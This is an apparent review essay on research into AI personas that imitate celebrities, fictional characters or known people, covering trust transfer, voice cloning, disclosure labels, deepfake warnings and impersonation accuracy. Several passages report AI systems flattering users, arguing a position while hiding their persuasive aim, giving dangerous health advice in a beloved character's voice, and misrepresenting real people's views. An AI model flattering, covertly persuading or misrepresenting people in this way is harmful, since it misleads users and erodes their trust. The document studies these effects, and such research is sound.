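Attachment is harder to vary than expertise, because researchers cannot turn someone into a fan. Leong, Danry and colleagues avoided this problem in *AI-Generated Virtual Instructors Based on Liked or Admired People Can Improve Motivation* (2022) by copying Elon Musk, about whom opinions already differed. They showed 134 people aged 18 to 35 a lecture based on the World Health Organization's training in vaccine safety. Half saw a lecturer with Musk's face and name, and the rest saw "Allen Mann", a man of the same age, race and sex whose face came from an image generator. The slides,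 script, gestures and synthetic voice were the same, and all the viewers knew in advance that the lecturer was AI-generated.

Before the lecture, viewers said whether they liked the person they were about to see. Of the 67 who saw Musk, 18 liked him, 36 were neutral and 13 disliked him. After the lecture, viewers rated how much they wanted to learn more advanced material from the same instructor, on a scale from 1 to 5. Those who liked Musk averaged 4.28, compared with 3.27 for Mann's viewers and 1.77 for those who disliked Musk.

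Dislike therefore lowered trust in the copy at least as much as liking raised it. Viewers who disliked Musk also felt more frustrated than Mann's viewers did. A company that licenses a divisive figure gets distrust from the figure's critics as well as trust from fans.

The more people liked or admired Musk, the more credible they found the lecturer, although Musk is not an authority on vaccine safety. This fits the evidence from human endorsers that attachment carries over from one subject to another. But Leong and colleagues did not account for how much expertise viewers thought Musk had. Some of his admirers may have believed that he would understand vaccines because he builds rockets.

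A bigger difficulty is that the researchers could randomly assign which face viewers saw, but not whether they liked the person. People who like Musk may also be keener on technology or more patient with a synthetic lecturer, which could affect how they rate the lecture. A fair comparison would be between Musk fans who saw Musk and Musk fans who saw Mann. Mann's viewers presumably included some Musk fans, but they can't be identified because Mann's viewers were asked their opinion only of Mann. Viewers also rated Musk shortly before they rated the lecture, and those who had just said they liked him may have rated the lecture to match.

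Leong and colleagues randomized only which instructor people saw, Musk or Mann. Their published averages for how happy the instructor made people feel allow a rough comparison of these two groups. Viewers who liked Musk averaged 4.33, neutral viewers 2.69 and those who disliked him 2.08. Weighted by group size, that comes to about 3.0 for all of Musk's viewers, against 2.8 for Mann's. A gap this small could easily be chance. In this mixed audience, the high ratings from people who liked Musk and the low ratings from those who disliked him nearly cancelled out.

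A week later, the viewers took a 20-question test on the lecture that penalized wrong answers. Scores did not differ reliably between people who liked Musk, people who disliked him and people who saw Mann. The 12 viewers who admired Musk most averaged 10.5, while the 16 who admired him moderately averaged 17.4. Leong and colleagues mention distraction as a possible reason some viewers did worse, but with so few people in each group, the gap may be due to chance. Hovland and Weiss likewise found that a trusted name affected readers' opinions but not how much they learned.

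Neither the questionnaire nor the test measured whether viewers believed the lecture, and a viewer can look forward to another lesson from Musk while still thinking he is wrong about vaccines.

### Known voices and famous faces that changed little

Leong and colleagues copied a face and left the voice alone. Kuch, Withanage Don and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens When a Virtual Character Speaks With the Cloned Voice*, did the opposite. They asked people to rate somebody they knew, from memory, on personality, likability and competence. The same people then watched a virtual character speak with a clone of that person's voice and with a clone of a stranger's voice. The character's face and words did not change. For each quality, the researchers calculated how far the character's rating was from the real person's:

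D = |rating of the real person − rating of the character|

If people transfer what they know about someone to a character with that person's voice, D should be smaller with the known voice than with the stranger's.

In the pilot, 17 students of a university lecturer watched clips of about 15 seconds. When the character had the lecturer's voice, its ratings moved closer to the lecturer's on likability and agreeableness, but did not move reliably on competence or any other personality trait.

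The main experiment was *preregistered*, meaning the researchers published their hypothesis and planned analysis in advance. They recruited followers of two online content creators, used longer statements and a better cloning system, and added a question about trust. Of the 208 people who started, 65 finished and passed the checks on attention and familiarity. Only extraversion ratings moved closer to the creator's. The pilot's results for likability and agreeableness did not replicate, and neither trust nor competence changed detectably.

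The researchers tested eight qualities, each with a 5% risk of a false positive. If the eight were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be about one in three:

1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34

The extraversion result could still be real, because people can hear how outgoing someone is more easily than most other traits, but it would not make anybody's advice more persuasive.

D measures how closely a follower's ratings of the creator and the character match, but not which rating is higher. Suppose a follower rates a creator 4 for trust, the character with a stranger's voice 3, and the same character with the creator's voice 5. D is 1 in both cases, even though the creator's voice raised the follower's trust in the character by two points. The experiment is therefore evidence against the idea that a voice transfers a whole personality, but weaker evidence that a known voice leaves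 trust unchanged.

Famous faces also failed to help a chatbot that answers voters' questions. Voting advice applications compare a person's opinions with the positions of political parties, and some include a chatbot that explains the issues. *How Life-like Digital Humans in Voting Advice Applications Can Stimulate Young Voters* (van Veggel, Liebrecht and Kamoen, 2025) reports two experiments with such a tool. In the first, held before the 2024 European elections, 81 students in academic education used a version whose chatbot appeared with a famous person's lifelike avatar, an unknown person's avatar or no body. The second experiment, with 199 students in vocational education, also varied the avatar's political expertise.

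Neither fame nor expertise improved the students' opinion of the tool, their political responses or the way they used it. But the students in the second experiment found the unknown avatars eerier than the famous ones, so a familiar face might do better in some comparisons only because a synthetic stranger is unsettling. Howard's double at Purdue may have benefited from the same effect.

Samples of this size can easily miss a modest effect. A rule of thumb gives the number of people needed in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations:

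n ≈ 16 ÷ d²

Endorsement by a human celebrity has an effect of 0.24 compared with no endorsement. Detecting an effect of that size for a copied celebrity would require about 280 people per group. If the 81 students were divided evenly among the three versions of the chatbot, each version had 27 users, enough to detect only a difference of about 0.77. Kuch and colleagues needed fewer people because each person rated both voices, but their 65 participants were still too few to detect a small effect reliably.

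### Why the results differ

The experiments that included an unfamiliar speaker differ in what they copied, whom they copied and how long people spent with the result.

| Experiment | What the copy shared with the figure | Who the figure was to the participants | Contact | Difference from an unfamiliar speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Face and voice | A professor they knew | Conversation in virtual reality | Higher ratings for knowledge, trust and liking |
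| Leong and colleagues | Face and name | A celebrity they liked, disliked or felt neutral about | One recorded lecture | More or less interest in further lessons, depending on liking |
| Kuch and colleagues, pilot | Voice | Their lecturer | Clips of about 15 seconds | Closer match on two of seven qualities |
| Kuch and colleagues, main experiment | Voice | A content creator they followed | Brief clips | Closer match on one of eight qualities |
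| van Veggel and colleagues | Lifelike avatar | A famous person | Questions to a chatbot | No improvement, but less eeriness in the second experiment |

A poor copy is one likely reason for a weak result. Many of Kuch and colleagues' participants recognised the creator's voice but complained about the character's stiff face and monotonous speech. Some thought the voice did not belong with the face. A few said the familiar voice made a bad impression slightly less bad.

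People who know a voice well also judge clones of it more harshly than strangers do. In *Perception and social evaluation of cloned and recorded voices*, Rosi, Soopramanien and McGettigan (2025) recorded and cloned the voices of pairs of people who knew each other. Forty-seven of the participants rated recordings and clones of their own voice and of the other person's, and 47 strangers rated the same voices. People who knew the speaker found the clones less trustworthy, attractive and competent than the recordings, or at best about equal, while strangers tended to prefer the clones.

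Rosi and colleagues suggest that speech models smooth out accents and speaking styles, which brings a voice closer to what most listeners like. Friends of the speaker notice that something is missing, even though strangers find the voice pleasant. This is a problem for anyone who sells a familiar persona, because the devoted fans who trust the figure most have also listened the longest and are the most likely to notice mistakes.

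People who knew the original speaker's voice gave higher ratings to clones that sounded more like it, so better cloning should reduce the penalty. But enjoying a clone may also make people hear more of a likeness, which could explain part of the link.

Faces seem to raise similar problems. *I don't like my avatar* (2025) compared participants' reactions to digital doubles of themselves, people they knew and strangers. Participants felt less affinity with avatars that had familiar faces and found them less real, especially when the faces were highly realistic. But they judged their own doubles more harshly than those of acquaintances or strangers, so some of the effect may be the ordinary discomfort of seeing oneself on video, which would not arise with a film star's avatar.

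Recognition may not require much detail. Siqi Guo, who worked on the Purdue experiment, told Purdue Polytechnic that a few distinctive features, such as thick black glasses, a beret or a characteristic hairstyle, were especially effective. Her examples were about people recognising themselves, but caricaturists use the same principle to draw politicians. A rough but recognisable copy could work better than a nearly perfect one, because a realistic face prompts people to compare it with the original.

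It is unclear whether a face carries more trust than a voice. Musk's face affected viewers' reactions although the voice was not his, while a creator's voice had little effect when it came from a stranger's face. Leong and colleagues also told viewers the lecturer's name and showed his picture before the lecture, so the name may have affected their reactions as much as the face did. To separate these effects, an experiment would have to present one figure's name, face and voice in every combination.

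The figure's relationship to the listener may matter too. The professor's double did well and the lecturer's voice had some effect. The content creators' voices had hardly any effect, and the famous avatars did not improve ratings of the voting tool.

Students who know a teacher in person have had a chance to learn how often the teacher is right, but a fan of a video maker may never have had that chance. This is a guess, because the evidence covers only one professor and one lecturer.

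Reactions to fame also vary more from listener to listener. In the European election experiments, some voters may have adored the famous figure, some may have disliked them and many may not have cared. As with Musk, these reactions could have cancelled out. An average effect of zero would then hide a large effect on fans, the people most likely to seek out a familiar persona.

### What a longer acquaintance might do

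Nearly all the contact in these experiments was brief, but a user can talk to a persona every evening for months. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of role-play on Character.AI, argues that a character who replies may create a stronger bond than one-way media do. Some users said they had missed real-life engagements to spend more time on the site. The study offers evidence about attachment among people who chose to use the site, but it does not show that they took the characters' advice.

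Stronger attachment to a persona does not necessarily mean that more trust has carried over from a familiar character or public figure. Michigan State University's *Why consumers connect with AI influencers* describes research on entirely computer-generated influencers. People could feel a social connection with them too, and those who felt it more strongly were more willing to buy what the influencers promoted. The research measured immediate responses to an endorsement, so it cannot show how the connection develops.

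If an invented character can form a bond of its own, a famous name may help most at the first meeting. After three months, a user might trust an AI version of her favourite film mentor and an invented mentor about equally, because both remember her dizzy spells and ask about her sister. She would trust the film mentor a great deal by then, but little of that trust would come from the film. A one-hour experiment would miss this, as would a survey that only measured current users' trust in their chatbots.

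### A friendly manner is not enough

Familiar personas are often warm and personal, so people may be responding to the manner and not to the figure. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) tested manner without a familiar figure. They told 407 people in the United Kingdom about an imaginary city that planned to build flood barriers. A group of experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100.

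They then talked to an AI assistant that argued against the experts, using the same arguments with everyone. With some participants, the assistant was warm, using greetings, praise and emojis. With others, it explained the arguments through the participant's own job, studies or hobbies, which the researchers call *contextualization*. A third group got both, and a fourth got neither. At the end, everyone decided about the budget again.

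The plain assistant reduced confidence in the experts the most. Warmth or contextualization alone made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive on the 100-point scale, while the two together made it about as persuasive as the plain version. Neither warmth nor contextualization had a detectable effect on how much participants trusted the assistant.

Yazan and colleagues offer several untested explanations. Praise and personal references may have made people suspect the assistant was trying to persuade them, much as an open recommendation seems to weaken a celebrity's endorsement. Emojis may have made it seem less competent. The references to people's backgrounds also made the answers about 21 words longer without adding anything about the budget.

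An AI's manner may matter more in other settings. PsyPost's *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted as a romantic partner* reports research in which human-like touches raised trust in an AI adviser. Flood budgets are also impersonal, and the city was imaginary, so no real homes were at risk. A lonely person who wants comfort might react to warmth quite differently. Still, the flood-budget result makes it hard to assume that a film mentor's gentle voice will persuade people by itself.

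Among participants who had first approved the budget, between 54% and 60% rejected it after talking to the assistant, with no detectable difference between the four versions. The 7-point change in confidence was apparently too small to affect what people decided. Measuring only confidence would have overstated how much the assistant's manner mattered.

These results also suggest that a familiar character or public figure may have limited room to increase an assistant's influence. More than half of the people who had agreed with the experts changed their minds after talking to an assistant with no name, face or history. Some might have done so anyway when asked a second time, since the study had no group without an assistant. But only 9.5% of those who had first rejected the budget later approved it, so people mostly moved toward the assistant's position.

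### Whether anyone follows the advice

A literature search in late 2026 found no experiment that measured whether people follow advice more often from an interactive AI speaking as a celebrity or fictional character than from an unfamiliar AI giving the same advice. Research on celebrity voice assistants or AI-generated advertisements may come closer to testing this than the work described here, although advertisements are a limited comparison because they don't answer questions.

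Researchers have studied parts of the problem separately. Yazan and colleagues measured decisions, but their assistant didn't imitate a specific person or character. *Trust Me, I'm a Chatbot* (Oleksa, 2026) examined whether a chatbot that talks like a friend gets people to conform to its advice on questions of judgment, but that chatbot didn't copy a known figure either. At Purdue, people talked to a copy of someone they knew and rated it afterwards.

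PsyPost also describes an experiment on investment advice. Participants were as likely to follow a romantic partner who had used AI as one who had not, and they preferred both to an AI on its own. The partner who used AI had seen its advice before passing it on. When an AI speaks as a familiar persona, nobody the listener knows has checked the advice, and people may or may not treat it the same way.

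To test this directly, researchers could first survey people about how they feel about a long list of figures. Weeks later, they could randomly assign each person to talk to an AI version of a figure they love, an AI version of a figure they know but do not care about, or an invented character. This would remove the main weakness of the Musk experiment, because everyone would have a favourite and whether they talked to theirs would be random. The software would have to give the same advice in every case and change only its manner of speaking.

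Participants would make one decision before the conversation and one after, preferably with some of their own money at stake. Some of the advice should be bad. If people follow a beloved figure's good advice more often than a stranger's, but reject bad advice from both equally often, the figure is doing them little harm. If they follow the figure's good and bad advice more often than the stranger's, affection has made them less careful.

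Such a test would need to be large. Suppose 50% of people follow a piece of advice from an invented character and 60% follow it from a favourite one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need almost 400 people in each group, more than took part in any of the experiments on copied figures. The test would also need a plain-text version, because every experiment on copied figures described so far used a face or a voice, and participants often complained about how these looked or sounded. The woman with the tablets reads her mentor's replies on a screen and imagines the voice from memory, so she has no cloned face or voice to find fault with.

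## Does saying "this is an AI" undo the effect?

*Disclosure*, the usual remedy for borrowed trust, means telling people that they are hearing or reading an AI and not the figure. Most people who talk to a persona already know this, and in experiments with chatbots a plain AI label has changed almost nothing. Warnings that include new information work better, but people still use some of what they heard from a speaker they know is fake.

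A label can help the woman with the tablets only if she learns something from it or if it makes her act on what she already knows.

### Knowing and responding

In the 1990s, Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass of Stanford University claimed that people treat computers and other media socially even when they know they aren't dealing with a person. They argued that human brains evolved in a world where almost everything that behaved socially was another person, so a machine that talks or gives praise sets off the same automatic responses as a person would. *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants* attributes this partly to people noticing that the machine can converse, which draws their attention away from the fact that it has no feelings.

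In the best-known experiment, a computer taught students some facts, tested them and praised its own teaching. The students then rated the computer, either on the same machine or on an identical one in another room. Those who used the same machine gave higher ratings, averaging 5.6 against 4.5, as if they were being polite to it. But each group had only about ten students. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 people, and both groups averaged 5.7.

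Heyselaar thinks that people respond socially to machines that are new to them and stop as the novelty wears off. Alternatively, today's students may have assumed the two computers were connected and been polite to both. The result counts against the claim that everyone responds socially to every machine. It is weaker evidence about personas, because the experiment deliberately used a computer that had no name or voice and never used the word "I".

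In research at Michigan State University, Zheran Liu, Juan Mundel and Patricia Huddleston found that people who knew an influencer was AI-generated judged her on how useful she was, as they might any technology, but also on whether they liked her and felt that she understood them. People can therefore respond socially to an influencer they know is an AI. The research does not show whether knowing weakened that response, because it had no comparison group that thought she was human. Leong and colleagues' experiment has the same limitation, since all their viewers knew that the lecturer with Elon Musk's face was an AI.

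### Betting money on a cloned voice

Schanke, Burtch and Ray, in *Dynamic Voice Clones Elicit Consumer Trust*, did include people who had no label, and they measured trust in money. Eyal Zamir, a legal scholar who reviewed the work for Jotwell, gives the payoffs. A player starts with $1.25 and can keep it or hand it to a partner. The partner can then take everything, leaving the player with nothing, or roll a die. The player gets nothing if the die shows 1 and $3.50 if it shows anything else. If q is the probability that the partner will roll, handing over the money is worth on average:

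q × 5/6 × $3.50 ≈ $2.92 × q

This is more than $1.25 when q is above about 0.43, so a player who hands over the money is betting that the partner will probably behave decently. A cautious player would want better odds than 43%.

The partner was always a computer program. Participants first phoned a number and read out a consent statement, which gave the researchers a recording they could use to clone the participant's voice. Before deciding, some participants heard a message from the partner, usually a promise to roll, in a clone of their own voice. Others heard the message in a stock male voice, read it as text or received no message. The researchers also told some participants that the partner was an AI.

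About 75% of the 1,118 participants handed over the money, whether or not they had been told that their partner was an AI. The figure was highest, at 89.5%, among people who heard a clone of their own voice and knew that the partner was an AI. This was reliably higher than for the stock voice, but not than for the clone without disclosure or for the text message. *Digital Lyrebirds*, the later journal article, also reports that people trusted a clone of their own voice more, with no evidence that disclosure weakened the effect.

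Disclosure may have made no difference because many participants had already guessed that the voice was artificial. The clones were made from telephone recordings and sounded rough. Schanke and colleagues contrast their result with a field experiment at a Chinese loan company, where a voice bot phoned customers to offer them a renewal. Telling customers that the caller was a bot cut renewals by 79.7%. People who answer the phone generally expect a human, so these customers probably hadn't guessed. Some may also have hung up because they dislike automated calls, without thinking the offer any less honest.

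Zamir points out that participants learned they were playing with a bot, but not that the bot was copying their voice. Familiar personas raise the same problem, because someone who reads "this is an AI" under a celebrity's face may still assume the celebrity wrote or approved the answers.

A person's own voice is also very different from a public figure's. According to *Digital Lyrebirds*, the clone worked at least partly because people felt the partner was similar to them. A film star sounds unlike most of his admirers, so they would have to trust his voice for some other reason. Kuch and colleagues detected no change in trust when a virtual character spoke with the voice of a content creator whom participants followed. The game shows that a voice's effect can persist despite disclosure, but it does not show that a celebrity's voice has such an effect.

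### Warnings on fake confessions and accusations

Viewers may not know that a realistic video is fake until they see a warning. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested such warnings in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, which reports three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people. In two of them, participants watched an invented local official, John Carter, apparently admit in a bar that he had taken a bribe. They rated his guilt from −3 to 3, where 0 meant "impossible to say". A comparison group saw a version in which slot machine noise covered the incriminating words.

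In the experiment with 275 people, those who saw the fake without a warning gave an average guilt rating of 2.14. The average was 0.62 among people who had just read that this particular video was a deepfake, and −0.29 in the comparison group. The share of the video's effect that the warning removed was therefore:

(2.14 − 0.62) ÷ (2.14 + 0.29) ≈ 0.63

With only 34 to 48 people in each of these groups, this is a rough estimate.

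The effect remained among some people who accepted the warning. In the experiment with 175 people, 52 of the 75 who received the warning agreed that the video was fake. Of those 52, 28 still concluded from the video that Carter was guilty. In another experiment, a vegan influencer appeared to confess to eating meat, and half of the 30 people who accepted the warning still believed the confession.

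These people may have been less confused than they seem, since Carter was invented and there was no real bribe to be wrong about. Some participants may have treated the confession as part of a story, as film audiences do when they conclude that a character committed the murder they saw on screen. Clark and Lewandowsky saw no sign of this in participants' written explanations, but could not rule it out.

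They also tested a general warning that deepfakes exist. It lowered people's belief in the confession but did not make them more likely to think the video was fake. It had the same effect on belief when the video was a genuine recording of the actor, lowering the average guilt rating from 2.18 to 1.49. A general warning can therefore make people doubt genuine material without helping them recognise a fake.

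*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two larger experiments, each with 1,250 people in the United Kingdom. Participants read about an invented hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a fake podcast clip in which a witness named a local politician as the driver. In the first experiment, a warning that the clip was a deepfake and probably false reduced belief in the accusation, but warned viewers still believed it more than people who never saw the clip.

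Spearing and colleagues suggest that people dislike a gap in a story and will fill it with whatever information they have. Participants had no other suspect. The mentor's advice about tablets could persist for a similar reason if a notice casts doubt on it but nobody gives the woman a better answer.

In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected family doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. The warning reduced belief in the accusation more when she was the doctor. This is encouraging because people probably give trusted figures the most weight, although the doctor also had more influence without the warning, which left more room for a reduction.

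The warning cut the doctor's advantage over the socialite roughly in half, judging from Spearing and colleagues' test statistics and assuming the groups were about equal in size. Viewers who had read that the clip was a deepfake still believed the accusation more when it seemed to come from the doctor, even though they did not think her clip any less likely to be fake. As with Oppenheimer and Pravda, comparing a trusted speaker with a disreputable one probably exaggerates what trust alone adds.

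All these clips were fixed recordings of strangers, so the experiments didn't test how well a warning works when people know the figure. Years of affection for the figure might make the warning less effective, but familiarity might also make it more effective, since a fan can tell when the words are out of character.

Advice also differs from testimony. A fake witness saw nothing, so her accusation is worthless as evidence. But a chatbot's suggestion of push-ups and lunges may be good whoever seems to be giving it. A user who follows it after reading an AI label has not necessarily made a mistake, though it would be a mistake to give the suggestion extra weight because it sounds like Schwarzenegger.

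It is also unclear how much the fake faces and voices contributed. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (Ching, Twomey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 22 studies and found that many never compared a deepfake with the same false claim in another form, such as text. Neither Clark and Lewandowsky nor Spearing and colleagues made that comparison, so a written accusation might have influenced people just as much despite a warning.

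### One label, a standing notice or a reminder

A persona's operator can show a label once, keep a notice on the screen or interrupt the conversation with reminders. The evidence on showing a label once is fairly consistent. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some were told that a human policy expert had, and some were told nothing. The messages moved opinions by an average of 9.74 percentage points, and the labels did not significantly change that effect.

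Labels can also change what people think of an AI without changing how much it influences them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested 2,610 people with a *sycophantic* AI, which tends to agree with its users and flatter them. A basic AI label did not affect their opinion of it. Labels warning of flattery lowered trust slightly, by at most 0.18 standard deviations, but people felt just as understood. The mentor's remark that the woman knows her own body better than any physician is an example of such flattery.

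The best evidence on notices that stay on the screen comes from Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. In their study, 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom talked with a chatbot that argued for one side of a policy issue. One group saw no notice. Another saw a card with an AI label before the conversation and a banner throughout it. The rest also saw the chatbot's actual instructions, including which position to argue for and an order to hide its aim.

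Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 with no notice, by 13.1 with the card and banner, and by 6.3 when people could read the instructions. The card and banner together did not reduce the effect, probably because between 98% and 99% of people in every group knew they had talked to an AI. Almost 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. The card and banner always appeared together, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a single label from that of a standing notice.

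The instructions worked better because they gave people new information. For a persona, the equivalent might be a notice that the operator has told the model to stay in character, agree with the user and keep the conversation going, if that is true. Nobody seems to have tested this. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that such a notice may lose its effect as people get used to it, and that it is only as accurate as the operator's account. It might also work less well for a persona that isn't arguing for a position, since users would have no attempt at persuasion to resist.

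The evidence is weakest for reminders during a conversation, although New York already requires companion chatbots to give one at least every three hours. In *CompanionSim* (2026), which uses synthetic data to study relationships between people and AI, an AI received lower ratings for likability, humanlikeness and trust when it said it was an AI. This is only a correlation, and an AI may be more likely to say so when a conversation is already going badly.

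Celeste Campos-Castillo and Linnea Laestadius, who study media and public health, doubt that reminders prevent attachment. In an interview, *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026), Campos-Castillo notes that people who feel close to chatbots generally know they are not human. A reminder could upset someone who has no other company, or encourage people to confide more, which tends to strengthen attachment. According to the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, the researchers also fear that reminders could contribute to suicidal thoughts in extreme cases. Because their article is a commentary rather than an experiment, it gives reasons to test reminders before requiring them but doesn't show how often they do harm.

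One possible advantage of reminders is their timing. Hovland and Weiss's students gradually stopped connecting an argument with its source, and a user could similarly forget a notice she saw when she signed up. A reminder could appear just as she asks about her tablets, before she decides what to do. Its wording would probably matter too, since "No doctor has checked this answer" is more useful at that moment than "I am an AI".

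Labels lower trust in some other settings. *AI disclosure dilemma*, from the Darden School of Business, describes two experiments with more than 4,000 people in which an "AI-generated" label reduced trust in news stories by 7 to 14 percentage points, whether the stories were true or false. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people were trusted less after they disclosed using AI. Readers would normally assume that a person wrote a news story or a colleague's email, so they learn something new from the disclosure. A celebrity who admits that an AI answers her fan mail could lose trust in the same way. Her fans would learn less from a label on an app that sells AI characters, because they would already expect an AI there.

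None of these studies of labels and reminders used a figure the participants already knew. To find out whether a notice reduces borrowed trust, researchers would have to compare a familiar persona with an unfamiliar one, both with the notice and without it:

change in borrowed trust = (familiar − unfamiliar, without notice) − (familiar − unfamiliar, with notice)

A notice that lowered trust in both personas equally would look effective in a simpler experiment but would leave borrowed trust unchanged.

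### When the character was never real

Labels are even less informative when the persona is fictional. A user might wonder whether a singer is really writing the messages, but already knows that the film mentor isn't.

People often respond to fiction much as they do to fact. Hartung, Withers and colleagues (2017), in *When Fiction Is Just as Real as Fact*, gave 1,742 people a short story and introduced it as based on either true or fictional events. The introduction made no difference to how people read. *Empowering Stories* describes how stories can also change what people believe about the real world without claiming to be accurate, but *These Are Just Stories, Mulder* found that fiction about conspiracies did not persuade its audience.

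In a film, the mentor gives advice to another character, and a viewer can enjoy it without acting on it. The chatbot advises the woman herself, about tablets in her kitchen. She knows that the mentor is invented, but not whether this answer is. It could come from the screenplay, from sound medical sources or only from the model's prediction of what he might say. A notice about the answer's source would give her information she cannot work out for herself.

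Designers could instead remove the features that make the software seem human. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that this could help users judge how far to trust an AI, although such measures still need testing wherever people use them. This would be hard with a familiar persona, because the user came for the mentor's voice, sayings and unhurried manner.

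## Would the real figure have said it, and is the advice sound?

A reply from a familiar persona can sound like the figure, match the figure's views and be correct, but none of these guarantees the others. The mentor's reply about blood-pressure tablets has his cadence and one of his sayings, but the screenplay gives him no view on the subject, and the advice is dangerous. A listener who recognises the voice can easily assume that the reply also reflects his views and is correct.

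A reply can be faithful to the figure but wrong. Linus Pauling, who won a Nobel Prize in chemistry, spent his later years recommending large doses of vitamin C for colds and cancer. Trials at the Mayo Clinic found no benefit for cancer patients, but an accurate imitation of Pauling would still recommend the vitamin to them.

Historical Figures, an early app that attracted attention in January 2023, let users chat with simulated leaders but got both their views and the facts wrong. Zane Cooper, a researcher who tried it, said it was as if all the ghosts had "hired the same PR consultants". Its Andrew Jackson claimed to have championed racial equality, although Futurism pointed out that the real president owned almost 100 slaves. Its Henry Ford blamed his reputation for antisemitism on "a few isolated incidents", according to Bunk. The Forward's *Artificial intelligence chat app lets you talk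 to virtual high-ranking Nazis* describes similarly whitewashed chats, including one in which a simulated Heinrich Himmler regretted everything.

### More authentic than the real answer

Later models are much better at passing for a particular person, at least with the general public. Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original*, took 520 answers by 112 panellists on Question Time, a BBC programme in which politicians and other public figures answer questions from an audience. They had GPT-4 Turbo, already an old model when the study came out, answer the same questions while impersonating the same panellists. Besides its training, the model had only the first paragraph of each panellist's Wikipedia article to work from.

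The researchers then showed answers to 948 British adults, who did not know that an AI had written some of them. They rated the imitations as more authentic, coherent and relevant than the panellists' real answers. The effect sizes run from 0 (no difference) to 1 (the imitation is always rated higher). When people saw one answer at a time, the imitations' advantage was 0.55 for authenticity, 0.82 for relevance and 0.84 for coherence. When they saw both answers side by side, the authenticity advantage fell to 0.28.

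The panellists were speaking live, under pressure, and sometimes avoided the question, which is probably part of the explanation. Herbold and colleagues examined 50 pairs of answers that raters had judged different in content. Only the model had addressed the question in 14 pairs, and only the panellist had in two.

Raters found a real answer less authentic when the researchers attributed it to a randomly chosen panellist. They were apparently comparing each answer with their idea of the speaker, which comes from the same sort of public material the model learned from. Suppose a politician agrees with her party on everything except nuclear power. An imitation that gives the party's line on nuclear power would misrepresent her, and most viewers would find it more authentic than her real answer.

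Fidelity requires a comparison with what the person really thinks, or at least with what they said. By that standard the imitations did less well. Raters judged about half of them different in content from the real answer and about a third similar. Of the 50 different pairs that the researchers examined, 13 took a different position on the issue. Applied to all 520 answers, this suggests that about one imitation in eight gave the panellist a position they had not taken:

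255/520 × 13/50 ≈ 0.13

With only 50 pairs, the true share could be from about 8% to 19%. The imitations that differed from the real answers did not seem noticeably less authentic. In a University of Passau press release, Annette Hautli-Janisz, one of the researchers, called this particularly problematic because someone could use such answers to spread false information about a speaker's views.

The same problem affects historical figures, whom many people know mainly from films and plays. In *The Miranda Hypothesis*, a talk to AI engineers, Thomas (2026) used an AI Abraham Lincoln's persuasive answer about presidential war powers to distinguish a recognisable personality from historical accuracy. In the talk's subtitle, Thomas blames the musical *Hamilton* for confusing the two.

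### Friends and forensic software are harder to fool

Question Time's viewers know the panellists only from public appearances. The Personal Imitation Game, introduced in *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), uses judges who know the person well. A player texts with two unnamed partners for up to ten minutes and has to say which is a friend and which is imitating that friend. When all three were human, players chose correctly in 17 of 30 rounds, which is not reliably better than chance.

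The researchers then built an AI copy of their lead author. It drew on an archive of 434,085 messages from about ten years of his conversations, a personality test, notes on his writing habits and a 2,400-word autobiography. Before each reply, software retrieved 50 relevant extracts from the archive, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the message. Twenty of his friends and colleagues played without knowing that an AI was involved. In 7 of 10 rounds, they chose the AI over a human friend imitating him, but in 13 of 20 they chose the real author over the AI.

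Neither result differs reliably from chance, so the experiment cannot establish whether the AI was better than a friend or worse than the original. The AI also copied only one person, who had to hold two conversations at once when he played against it. The friends' explanations are more informative. They noticed too many emojis and the same slangy greeting three times. One friend had called him incompetent and was suspicious when he did not argue back. The AI also brought up an Egyptian temple in a New York museum for no apparent reason, but did not respond to a mention of New Orleans, where the man it was copying had been on a bachelor trip.

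The copy had exaggerated his manner and missed much of what lay behind it. Wellyanto and colleagues note that their instructions may be partly to blame, since telling the model to stay on topic could discourage disagreement. They also describe another project, the Individual Turing Test, in which AI replies fooled strangers much more easily than acquaintances. Further training on a person's messages captured everyday style better, while retrieving past messages worked better for opinions and preferences. A builder who picks the method with the more convincing voice may therefore get a less faithful copy of the person's views.

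Forensic linguists have software for testing whether two texts share an author. Many of these methods measure features such as word choice and punctuation, and then calculate a likelihood ratio:

LR = p(this similarity | same author) ÷ p(this similarity | different authors)

Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, had GPT-4o rewrite emails, text messages and tweets in the style of particular people. Its imitations were not good enough to get past established methods of verifying authorship. Some methods were better at rejecting the AI's imitations than at rejecting genuine texts by other people, partly because the AI used a more varied vocabulary.

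Newer models have not solved the problem. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) asked six models available in January 2026 to imitate 100 Amazon reviewers, given a sample of each reviewer's writing. The distance in style between two reviews averages 0.20 when the same person wrote both and 0.37 when different people did. An imitation passed if its distance from the sample was below about 0.26. Most of the models struggled to meet this threshold. Gemini 3 Pro came closest, but it copied phrases and whole sentences from the samples far more than human writers repeat themselves.

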